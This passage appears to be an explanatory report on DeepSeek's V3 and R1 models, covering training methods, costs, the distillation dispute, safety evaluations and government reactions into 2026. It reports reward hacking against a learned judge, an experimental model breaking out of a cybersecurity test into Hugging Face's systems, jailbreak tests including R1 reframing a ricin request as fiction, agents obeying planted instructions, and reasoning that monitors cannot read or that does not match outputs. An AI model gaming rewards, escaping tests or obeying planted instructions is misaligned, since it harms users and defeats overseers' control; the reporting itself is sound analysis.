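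On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. o1's accuracy rose as OpenAI used more computation for reinforcement learning and as the model worked longer on each problem. Developers could now improve a model without making it larger or finding more text to train it on.

OpenAI showed customers only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage and partly because it hoped to monitor the raw reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. That monitoring would work only if nobody had trained the model to make its thoughts look acceptable. Hiding the reasoning also made o1 harder to distill, because a rival could pay for its answers but couldn't easily collect the reasoning behind them. OpenAI had not published its training method in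 any detail either.

### How V3 kept training cheap

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Much of the network consists of blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called a router scores 256 experts and activates the eight that score highest. A shared part of the network also processes every token, and in total about 1/18 of the model is active, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025).

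This design can fail if the router keeps choosing the same few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. To avoid that harm, DeepSeek mainly adjusted the routing scores after each training step, slightly lowering those of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones.

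DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with numbers stored in 8 bits rather than the more common 16. Shorter numbers take less memory and suitable chips process them faster, but they introduce rounding errors, so DeepSeek kept higher precision for the most sensitive calculations. It said nobody had shown that this worked for such a large model before.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a twelfth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 outscored in DeepSeek's tests. It is also a thirtieth of the threshold in SB 1047, so the vetoed bill would not have covered V3 or R1.

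### Rewarding answers that beat the average

DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave it no examples of good reasoning to imitate. The training repeated four steps:

1. Choose a question whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a programming task with tests.
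2. Have the model write 16 answers, each with its reasoning.
3. Reward an answer for being correct and for putting the reasoning and the result in the right places. The content of the reasoning earns nothing.
4. Adjust the weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest become less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on a number called the advantage. For answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ, it is:

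*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem whose solution is 12, and one of them is correct. If answers are rewarded only for correctness, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Model's result | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
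| 12 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 14 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 24 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The training makes the whole first answer more likely, including any useful habit in its reasoning, such as checking a calculation. If three of the four answers had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a rare success on a hard problem counts for more than a routine one. If all four had been right or all four wrong, no answer would have beaten the average and the model would have learned nothing about correctness. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

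The usual method trains a second network, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. DeepSeek used the group's average reward instead, which saved memory and computation. DeepSeek also limited how far any one update could change the model.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek had not taught it these habits directly. But V3's training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, so reinforcement learning may mostly have strengthened habits the base model already had.

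R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through its reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then had the resulting model answer many problems several times each and kept only the correct answers, which left about 600,000 examples of reasoning. It added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks. After fine-tuning the base model on all of these examples, it ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

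No computer program can check whether an answer is helpful, so DeepSeek trained another model to judge that. In one experiment, the model in training learned to exploit the judge's flaws, and its reward rose while its performance on programming tasks got worse. This is called reward hacking. Many fears about misalignment come from the same problem, that training can produce a system that pursues the reward instead of what its developers wanted, and this was a small, measurable example of it. DeepSeek responded by using the judge for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of training.

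### R1 beside o1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Guo and colleagues compared it with the 17 December 2024 version of o1, using scores OpenAI had published. The scores for o1-preview, the early version available to customers from September 2024, come from OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
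| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 85.5% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | – | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | – | 47.0% | 30.1% |

The AIME set has 30 problems, so R1's lead there is less than one problem. The two models were about equal in mathematics and contest programming, but R1 was behind in science and far behind in factual recall. The weakness in recall fits the 2023 finding by Gudibande and colleagues that a model gets most of its knowledge from its base training.

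R1 might have seen some test questions in training. DeepSeek removed passages that matched them word for word, but admitted that paraphrases could remain. A better check is a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after V3's training data ended. R1 scored 78.8% on it and OpenAI's smaller o1-mini scored 67.6%, so R1's ability in mathematics was largely real.

R1 had weaker safeguards than o1. In DeepSeek's test of 1,120 questions about crime, discrimination and other sensitive subjects, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, compared with 9.0% for o1. DeepSeek's online service reduced R1's rate to 8.5% with a filter that checks for suspicious keywords and then uses V3 to review the conversation. The filter does not come with the weights. DeepSeek advised other companies to build something similar, but someone running a private copy for harmful purposes has no reason to. GPT-4o's rate was 22.0%,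 so R1 was not unusually permissive for its time.

### What the cost figures leave out

DeepSeek calculated both of its published costs by counting GPU-hours and assuming a rental price of $2 for each.

| | V3's final training run | R1's reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2,788,000 | 147,000 |
| Cost | $5.576 million | $294,000 |
| What it covers | Base training, longer inputs and a brief final stage | R1-Zero, creation of examples and R1 itself |
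| What it leaves out | Earlier research and test runs, staff, purchase of chips | V3's base training, trials on a smaller model, staff, purchase of chips |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a total of $5.576 million and immediately notes the main exclusion, earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. A less obvious exclusion is the cost of making an early R1-type model, whose outputs V3 learned from in the brief final stage of its training.

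DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. Rent is a reasonable way to charge for the chips while they are in use, but buying them at an illustrative $30,000 each would cost about $61 million, not including a building or electricity. Someone who rented the chips could avoid that upfront cost, but would still need staff who knew which experiments to run.

People misleadingly compared the $5.6 million with an American company's whole AI budget, which also pays for salaries, failed runs and data centres. They also often treated it as the price of R1. A similar mistake followed in September 2025, when Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper with the $294,000 figure. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said that DeepSeek had "made the market-shaking LLM for $300,000", though the article explained that this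 came on top of about $6 million for the base model.

Even so, R1 was cheap to train, using about $5.9 million of computing for its base and reasoning training combined, while Scientific American put the cost of rival models at tens of millions. The GPU-hours are plausible because they imply that each chip performed around 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during base training, roughly a third of an H800's maximum speed at 16-bit precision.

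The $294,000 may be the more important figure for the spread of AI abilities. Adding o1-like reasoning cost only about 5% as much as training V3, so any company with a comparable base model could afford to try it. DeepSeek had also published its method, which OpenAI had not done for o1.

### Copies for tens or hundreds of dollars

Academic groups got some of the same abilities for much less money by starting from models that Alibaba had published. The first of these copies, *Sky-T1*, came out shortly before R1. The NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, trained it on 17,000 examples of reasoning by QwQ, another open-weight model from Alibaba. The team discarded wrong answers and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini tidy up the rest.

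Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, needed only 1,000 training examples, which they took from Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model. They chose difficult, varied questions. To make their model reason longer, they blocked the marker that ends its reasoning whenever it was about to stop, and inserted the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and corrected its count to three after the insertion.

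*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on a small scale. Its model was trained on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, and learned to test possible solutions and check its own work. The computing cost less than $30.

| | Sky-T1 | s1 | TinyZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights |
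| Training data | 17,000 examples from QwQ | 1,000 examples from Gemini | Number puzzles with automatic checks |
| Computing for the final run | 152 GPU-hours, about $450 | 7 GPU-hours, about $20 | Under $30 |
| Result | AIME: 16.7% to 43.3% | AIME: 26.7% to 56.7% | Learned one number game |

(The $20 for s1 applies NovaSky's hourly price to the 26 minutes that Muennighoff and colleagues spent training on 16 GPUs.)

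NovaSky described Sky-T1 as on par with o1-preview, but that is true only on some tests. NovaSky reported a score of 40.0% for o1-preview on the AIME, while OpenAI had reported 44.6%, slightly above Sky-T1. On doctoral-level science, Sky-T1 scored 56.8% and o1-preview 75.2%. Small differences on the AIME also mean little, since two teams measured the same starting model at 16.7% and 26.7%.

The prices leave out even more costs than DeepSeek's did. Alibaba had paid to train the starting models, and Alibaba and Google had paid to develop the models that wrote the examples. Muennighoff and colleagues also generated 59,000 examples before choosing their 1,000, and tested two Qwen models on the questions to find the hard ones. TinyZero was not trained on a stronger model's reasoning, but it depended on Alibaba's weights and DeepSeek's method, and it learned a much narrower skill.

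These copies nevertheless improved on their starting models at reasoning, whereas Alpaca and its successors in 2023 had picked up ChatGPT's style without doing better on reasoning tests. The s1 model more than doubled its starting model's score on hard mathematics. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who co-wrote the s1 paper, had said of Alpaca that the base model was the bottleneck. By 2025 Alibaba had published much stronger base models, and the new training examples contained full reasoning. Only just over half of s1's examples reached the right answer, so the model was probably learning how to work through a problem rather than memorising solutions.

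Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct looked mediocre at competition mathematics, but had enough knowledge to become good at it after half an hour of training. A developer that tests a model only as released could miss an ability that someone else can later bring out for $20. Nobody has shown that dangerous skills are as easy to bring out, and mathematics has the advantage of clear answers. But the example supports SB 1047's requirement that developers test for the effects of later fine-tuning.

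### The dispute over distillation

In January 2025, news reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If the researchers were right, R1 was partly a distilled copy, and its cost is weaker evidence of what DeepSeek could do alone.

DeepSeek told Nature's referees that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues wrote that they had trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books. They acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from those models indirectly, but said they had not added such text on purpose.

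Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that this rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not be certain but thought other laboratories' replications had shown that DeepSeek's method works without OpenAI's examples. The replications are good evidence that DeepSeek did not need to distill o1, but they cannot rule out that it did, and DeepSeek has not published its training data for others to check.

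The US government took OpenAI's side in September 2026. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek and five other companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, often through intermediaries that hid who was making the requests. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said DeepSeek had used it for both V3 and R1. They also called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

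The agencies' list of the models that DeepSeek distilled is weak evidence about the original R1. At least eight of the 12 models came out after R1, and the list does not include o1. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, so some of the later models could have contributed to those versions. But the agencies dated the activity from late 2024 to mid-2025, and two of the listed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out only in August and September 2025. Either the dates are wrong or the list includes work on later DeepSeek models. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which DeepSeek could have used before releasing R1.

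R1's main fine-tuning set had about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. A few billion tokens distilled from American models could therefore have supplied a set that size, and s1 shows that far fewer can make a large difference. But even 10 billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the text in V3's base training, which accounted for nearly all of the computing cost. Distillation might have saved DeepSeek a lot of research and improved R1's answers, but it cannot explain why the base training was so cheap. V3's design is a much better explanation.

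The agencies wrote that the whole Chinese AI industry had turned to distillation to narrow the gap with American models. They advised American companies to watch for suspicious usage and, when they suspect distillation, to subtly alter their models' answers to make them less useful to copiers. If distillation matters as much as the agencies believe, these measures could lengthen the lag. Tunstall had put more weight on the training method, telling Scientific American that reinforcement learning alone could produce very high performance. The measures would probably have achieved less in R1's case, because DeepSeek had an efficient base model and a training method that other laboratories could reproduce.

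## How researchers and governments reacted to DeepSeek

Shares in Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies train on, fell about 17% in the week after DeepSeek released R1. Some researchers and officials expected abilities like R1's to spread beyond anyone's control, and some expected criminals to use them. Others feared that China would overtake the United States, or that training like DeepSeek's would produce models whose reasoning nobody could follow. R1 was much better evidence for some of these fears than for others, and governments acted mostly on the fear about China.

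### Could anyone now build a reasoning model?

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, Clark (2025) wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 397*, that DeepSeek had made the proliferation of AI certain. His main evidence was an experiment that most press coverage had overlooked. DeepSeek had fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Although nobody had used reinforcement learning to train those models to reason, the best of them approached OpenAI's o1-mini in programming contests and beat it on a mathematics test.

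Clark concluded that a government that wanted to limit who could build reasoning models would have to control chips and electricity, and also keep people from copying the written reasoning of existing models. OpenAI had tried to prevent such copying by hiding o1's reasoning. Clark called R1's release a "one-way ratchet" and considered these controls "moot", because anyone could now use the public weights to produce as many examples of reasoning as they liked on their own machines. DeepSeek had also published its training method, so people could instead train their own model to generate the examples.

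He was right on the narrow point, and if anything too cautious, since s1 later got a large improvement from only 1,000 examples. But his argument assumes a strong base model, and few organisations could afford to train one. It had become certain that reasoning ability would spread, but only up to roughly R1's level, because R1's examples could not teach other models to reason much better than R1 did. A laboratory that built a much better model and hid that model's reasoning would have the same protection OpenAI had before R1.

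Clark seems to have seen it this way too. According to Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos‑Backed Anthropic Co‑Founder Says DeepSeek Hype Is 'Overblown'*, he said that spring that the excitement about DeepSeek was "perhaps a bit overblown" and put its new model six to eight months behind American ones. In June, he told a House committee that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). This is compatible with what he wrote in January, because an ability can spread permanently while the leaders move on to the next one. The spread matters more for misuse, since a criminal only needs a model that is good enough for the crime, while who is ahead matters more for rivalry between countries.

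### How weak were R1's safeguards?

Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, ran the most widely reported test of R1 with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. They chose 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 requests that a safe model should refuse. A program then tried to jailbreak R1 by searching for wordings that would get past its refusals. The program succeeded on all 50 requests, and the test cost less than $50.

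The headlines usually left out how the other models had done:

| Model | Weights | Requests on which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Open | 96% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Closed | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | Closed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Closed | 36% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Closed | 26% |

In Cisco's test, DeepSeek's R1 complied with all 50 harmful requests and Meta's Llama complied with 48. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* reported the results for Llama and o1-preview, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reported Claude's. A model that complies 96% of the time, as Llama did, would still comply with all 50 requests in about one test out of eight, so the test can't show that R1 was any worse than Llama.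 It does show that both were much easier to jailbreak than Claude or o1-preview.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", but this is hard to reconcile with Cisco's own results. Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly in its tests, although Meta used about twelve times as much computation to train it as DeepSeek used for V3. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put little effort into safety training.

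Some of the policy debate then relied on a misreading of the Cisco test. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of the harmful requests and Gemini 64%, but those were the shares that got through. (SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* gives the best result of the six models as o1's, with 26% getting through.) The error made R1 look uniquely unsafe, and the article went on to recommend that President Trump ban DeepSeek.

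Cisco's test measured resistance to a determined attacker. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also covers harmful requests made without a jailbreak. The researchers gave 200 HarmBench requests to R1 and three other open-weight models, and an automatic classifier judged the answers. They then had R1 write jailbreaks and tried those on all four models.

| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers with R1's jailbreaks |
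|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 13.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 0.5% | 73.0% |

R1 was clearly the most permissive model on plain requests. The gap was widest for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave harmful answers to 13 of 28 requests (46.4%) and V3 to one (3.6%). R1 is V3 with added reasoning training, which may have made it less cautious. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) also rated R1 as riskier than V3, and found that both produced more harmful material in English than in Chinese.

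The second column is more worrying for people who rely on refusals, because Google's Gemma refused nearly everything until somebody used a jailbreak, and then it did no better than R1. R1's skill also made the attacks easier to write. In one case it rewrote a request for a recipe for ricin, a poison, as a novelist's request for help with a thriller.

DeepSeek compared less well with OpenAI's newer reasoning models. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that R1-0528, the May 2025 version, gave harmful answers to 30.0% of 120 requests, compared with 5.8% for OpenAI's o3. On 96 jailbreaks, the rates were 39.6% and zero. Arrieta and Ugarte (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, ran the largest test, with 1,260 inputs, and judged 12% of DeepSeek's answers unsafe, compared with 1.2% of o3-mini's. But they used the "70b version", which is Meta's Llama fine-tuned on examples from R1, so their result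 is weak evidence about R1 itself.

Some of the harshest figures on R1's safety are DeepSeek's own, published in *DeepSeek-R1*. R1 gave safe responses to only 35.0% of HarmBench requests without the filter that protects DeepSeek's website, and to 89.3% with it. DeepSeek attributed much of the low score to copyright, since HarmBench counts printing the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" as unsafe. Across six safety benchmarks, the unfiltered model averaged 85.9% and the filtered one 95.0%, slightly above o1's 93.6%. R1's measured safety therefore depends a good deal on the test and on whether "R1" means the filtered website or the weights alone.

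How models rank on refusing harmful requests matters less than it seems when their weights are public, because users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Llama 2 was far more cautious than R1, yet about $200 of fine-tuning made it answer anything. Someone with the skill and motivation to do that gains little from R1's weak safeguards. The weakness matters more for people who use a copy that someone else hosts, and for companies that build products on the model without adding a filter.

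Researchers at the security company Check Point found criminals using DeepSeek to make malware that steals passwords and payment details, according to CSIS. CSIS also reported that criminals had used closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write phishing emails and improve existing malware. It argued that DeepSeek let unskilled people do more, but did not compare how much damage criminals did with DeepSeek and with closed models.

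### Amodei on biological weapons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that Anthropic had tested whether models would produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said R1 did worse than basically any other model the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever".

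He didn't say how many questions Anthropic had asked or name the other models, so outsiders can't check the claim or tell whether it would also have applied to Llama. It is roughly consistent with the 13 out of 28 in the HarmBench category, allowing for harder questions and more persistent testers. But the claim is only about whether a model refuses to answer. A model can answer every question about weapons and still be too unreliable to get anyone closer to having one. The Llama 2 exercise had the same limitation.

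Amodei himself didn't think the models of early 2025 were "literally dangerous in this way", but thought they might be later that year or the next. That forecast has held up fairly well. Anthropic's 2026 trial found that biologists planned a biological attack much better with AI, though it tested Anthropic's own model.

### Amodei on the race with China

Since 2022 the United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* to answer critics who thought R1 had discredited this policy. They reasoned that if a Chinese company could match o1 for $6 million, the restrictions had failed or no longer mattered.

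Amodei replied that DeepSeek's costs were about what one should expect. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. He said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, but if an American model cost $40 million, then a year later an equally good one should cost around $10 million. V3 was somewhat worse than the best American models, and Amodei generously put the difference at a factor of two in cost, which lowers the expected cost to $5 million. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million. If costs fell sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues later estimated, V3 cost slightly more than expected.

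So V3 was on the trend, but this time a Chinese company had got there first. R1 impressed Amodei less. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, so several companies could briefly afford to compete. He expected that to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions or billions on it.

This also explains why he thought investors had misread the news. When training gets cheaper, companies spend as much as before, or more, to train a better model, because better models are worth so much. Demand for chips should therefore go up, so he found the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling.

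DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei argued that the export controls were not designed to stop purchases on that scale, which smugglers can hide. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips, and $100 billion of chips is much harder to hide. If China couldn't get enough chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and they might be able to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI.

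The first half of the essay is convincing. A model trained on 2,048 chips is weak evidence of whether China could get a million. The second half rests on more assumptions, chiefly that an American lead would make people safer. Amodei explained this argument better to ChinaTalk. He said that if two rivals are level, neither can risk slowing down for safety, but if the United States is two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making sure its systems are safe. He called two years the most anyone could hope for and admitted that the plan might be futile.

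In 2026 the lead was much shorter. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best public American models. In July, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as an OpenAI model released six months before it, and about as capable at hacking as an Anthropic model released only four months before it. American laboratories have better models in-house, so their full lead is somewhat longer. But if they had stopped for six months to work on safety, they would have lost most or all of their public lead.

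People who mainly fear misalignment have another reason to dislike the plan. Using AI to build smarter AI, quickly, in order to stay ahead of China, is one of the situations in which they think humans are most likely to lose control. Amodei did take this danger seriously, and he asked DeepSeek's engineers to do so too. His answer was that a bigger lead would leave more time to deal with it. That works only if the leader actually spends the time on safety, and the essay, which is about winning, doesn't say what would make it do so. (Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, so restrictions on DeepSeek's chips are good for its business.)

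Open weights hardly matter to Amodei's argument, as he told ChinaTalk. He said he would have written almost the same essay if DeepSeek had sold R1 as a closed service, and called the availability of weights "mostly a red herring". He would object to publishing a very powerful model for the same reason he would object to China stealing it. Clark, his co-founder, had a different concern and was also right to give the published weights more importance, because anyone who had them could teach other models to reason.

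### Reasoning that people can't follow

The reaction most relevant to misalignment got much less attention. Perrigo's Time article *DeepSeek's hidden warning for AI safety* (2025) reported that some safety researchers were alarmed by a detail in DeepSeek's paper. An early version of the model had switched between English and Chinese while solving problems, and it solved fewer of them when DeepSeek forced it to keep to one language.

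Safety teams read a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour, as OpenAI hoped to do with o1. DeepSeek had not rewarded its model for keeping its reasoning readable. If a mixture of languages works slightly better than plain English, a model given enough training of this kind might develop a shorthand that works even better but that no human can read.

R1 is fairly weak evidence that this will happen. A bilingual reader can follow a mixture of English and Chinese. DeepSeek also fixed most of the problem by training the model on readable examples, and the finished R1 did slightly better on the AIME than the hard-to-read R1-Zero. R1 had extra training, so this isn't a fair test of how readability affects performance, but readability can't have hurt performance very much. The important question is how this effect changes as companies spend a thousand times more on this kind of training,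 and an early model from 2025 isn't enough to answer it.

Readable reasoning can mislead people as well. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that when R1 was asked to draw objects using keyboard characters, the final drawing often didn't match the reasoning just before it. The reasoning was in plain language, but anyone who used it to predict the drawing in those cases would have been wrong. This seems to me at least as serious for monitoring as the language switching, and it was present in the finished model.

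Fears of misuse and of misalignment lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model should show users its reasoning, as R1 does. R1's reasoning sometimes contains harmful details even when the final answer is careful. In DeepSeek's own HarmBench test, hiding the reasoning raised the unfiltered model's safety score from 35.0% to 58.0%. A developer who worries about criminals would hide it, as OpenAI did with o1. But outside researchers need to see the reasoning to catch a model scheming, and R1 gave many of them their first chance to study the full reasoning of a model that good.

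### What governments did in 2025

The first official responses concerned DeepSeek's app. CSIS reported that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked it or banned it from government devices. NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use it, and the governor of Texas ordered a similar ban. The app stores users' data in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services.

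That is a sensible reason to keep an app off an official's phone, but it has little to do with open weights, because someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends nothing to DeepSeek. The bans also weren't meant to deal with criminals who had downloaded the model, and did nothing about them.

On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government wanted it to focus on how people could use AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute got a new team on criminal misuse and would not work on bias or free speech. The change came less than four weeks after R1's release, but the government did not present it as a response to DeepSeek, and the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection. The institute still worked on misalignment under its new name, and that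 July it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

In April the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report accusing DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, slanting answers to suit the Party, distilling American models and using Nvidia chips covered by export controls. The committee wanted tighter controls on chips. Its accusations mostly concern China's government and unfair competition, and would apply equally to a closed Chinese model.

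Clark testified to the same committee in June that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, because "we have to get safety right". He was trying to bring misalignment and misuse back into a discussion that had become almost entirely about who was ahead.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, treated open weights as a way to compete. It argued that open models could become the standard in business and research worldwide, and that the United States should therefore have the leading ones, built on American values. It proposed easier access to computing power for researchers and start-ups, and left the decision about whether to publish a model to its developer. A year earlier, NTIA had also declined to restrict open weights, but only because it lacked evidence of marginal risk, whereas the Action Plan actively encouraged them. The plan also called for research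 on controlling and interpreting AI systems and for tests of the most capable models for national security risks, but it did not make open release depend on these concerns.

The plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. On 30 September CAISI published its results for R1, R1-0528 and the newer DeepSeek V3.1. It used 19 benchmarks to compare them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

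| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost at similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 |
| Obedience to hidden malicious instructions | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey |
| Openly malicious requests, with a common jailbreak | R1-0528 answered 94%, American models 8% |
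| Misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |
| Downloads of DeepSeek models | Up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

The test of hidden instructions covers a danger that the earlier studies missed. An attacker can plant instructions in the emails and web pages that an AI agent reads as it works, and so harm a user whose only mistake was choosing a model that follows them. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords.

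How bad the jailbreak result looks depends on which models are used for comparison. The four American models did not include Meta's Llama, which had done about as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The results support a narrower warning against using these particular models as agents without extra protection.

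American models had lost their cost advantage by the spring of 2026, when CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The growth in downloads is also awkward for Lutnick, because users had presumably seen some of the warnings about DeepSeek's security and kept downloading its models.

### Chinese open models in 2026

American open models did find users. People downloaded gpt-oss at least twice as often in its first month as they had downloaded R1, based on figures CAISI gave when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. But this did not become a lasting lead. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cited a Mozilla finding that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026.

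One incident shows why companies want such models. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall reported that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed American models, but their safeguards kept them from analysing some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. One case doesn't settle much, but here a closed model caused the incident and an open one helped the defenders, which is the reverse of what most warnings about DeepSeek would suggest.

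Beijing decides whether Chinese companies can keep publishing their best models. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that analysts thought this practice might change. One of them, Mark Witzke, expected that China might find open models too dangerous to release as they approached the abilities of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had at first restricted to selected American organisations.

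Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought that Beijing had not decided whether to restrict them. In a speech that July, President Xi Jinping had called for China to encourage open source, which many people took as an endorsement of open weights, but he had also asked for better measures against loss of control. Webster noted that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, so it must have considered the risk from models such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 acceptable. In return it got prestige, foreign users and a way to undercut expensive American companies. Another benefit was that customers who run the models on their own chips don't use up China's limited supply.

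Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would change this. The best models need very expensive hardware, and the state already watches the platforms where a dissident would have to reach people. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese targets were a more plausible trigger. American researchers had similar fears about the misuse of R1, and China's may well grow as its companies' models get better at hacking.

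## Preventing spread or preparing for it: the 2025 dispute

By early 2025 many people expected that AI would eventually help someone attack a power grid or make a dangerous virus, but they disagreed about what governments should do before then. In March, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued for keeping such abilities out of terrorists' hands. In April the policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, replied that this could work only for a while, and that governments should use the time to build defences.

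### Guarding chips, weights and models

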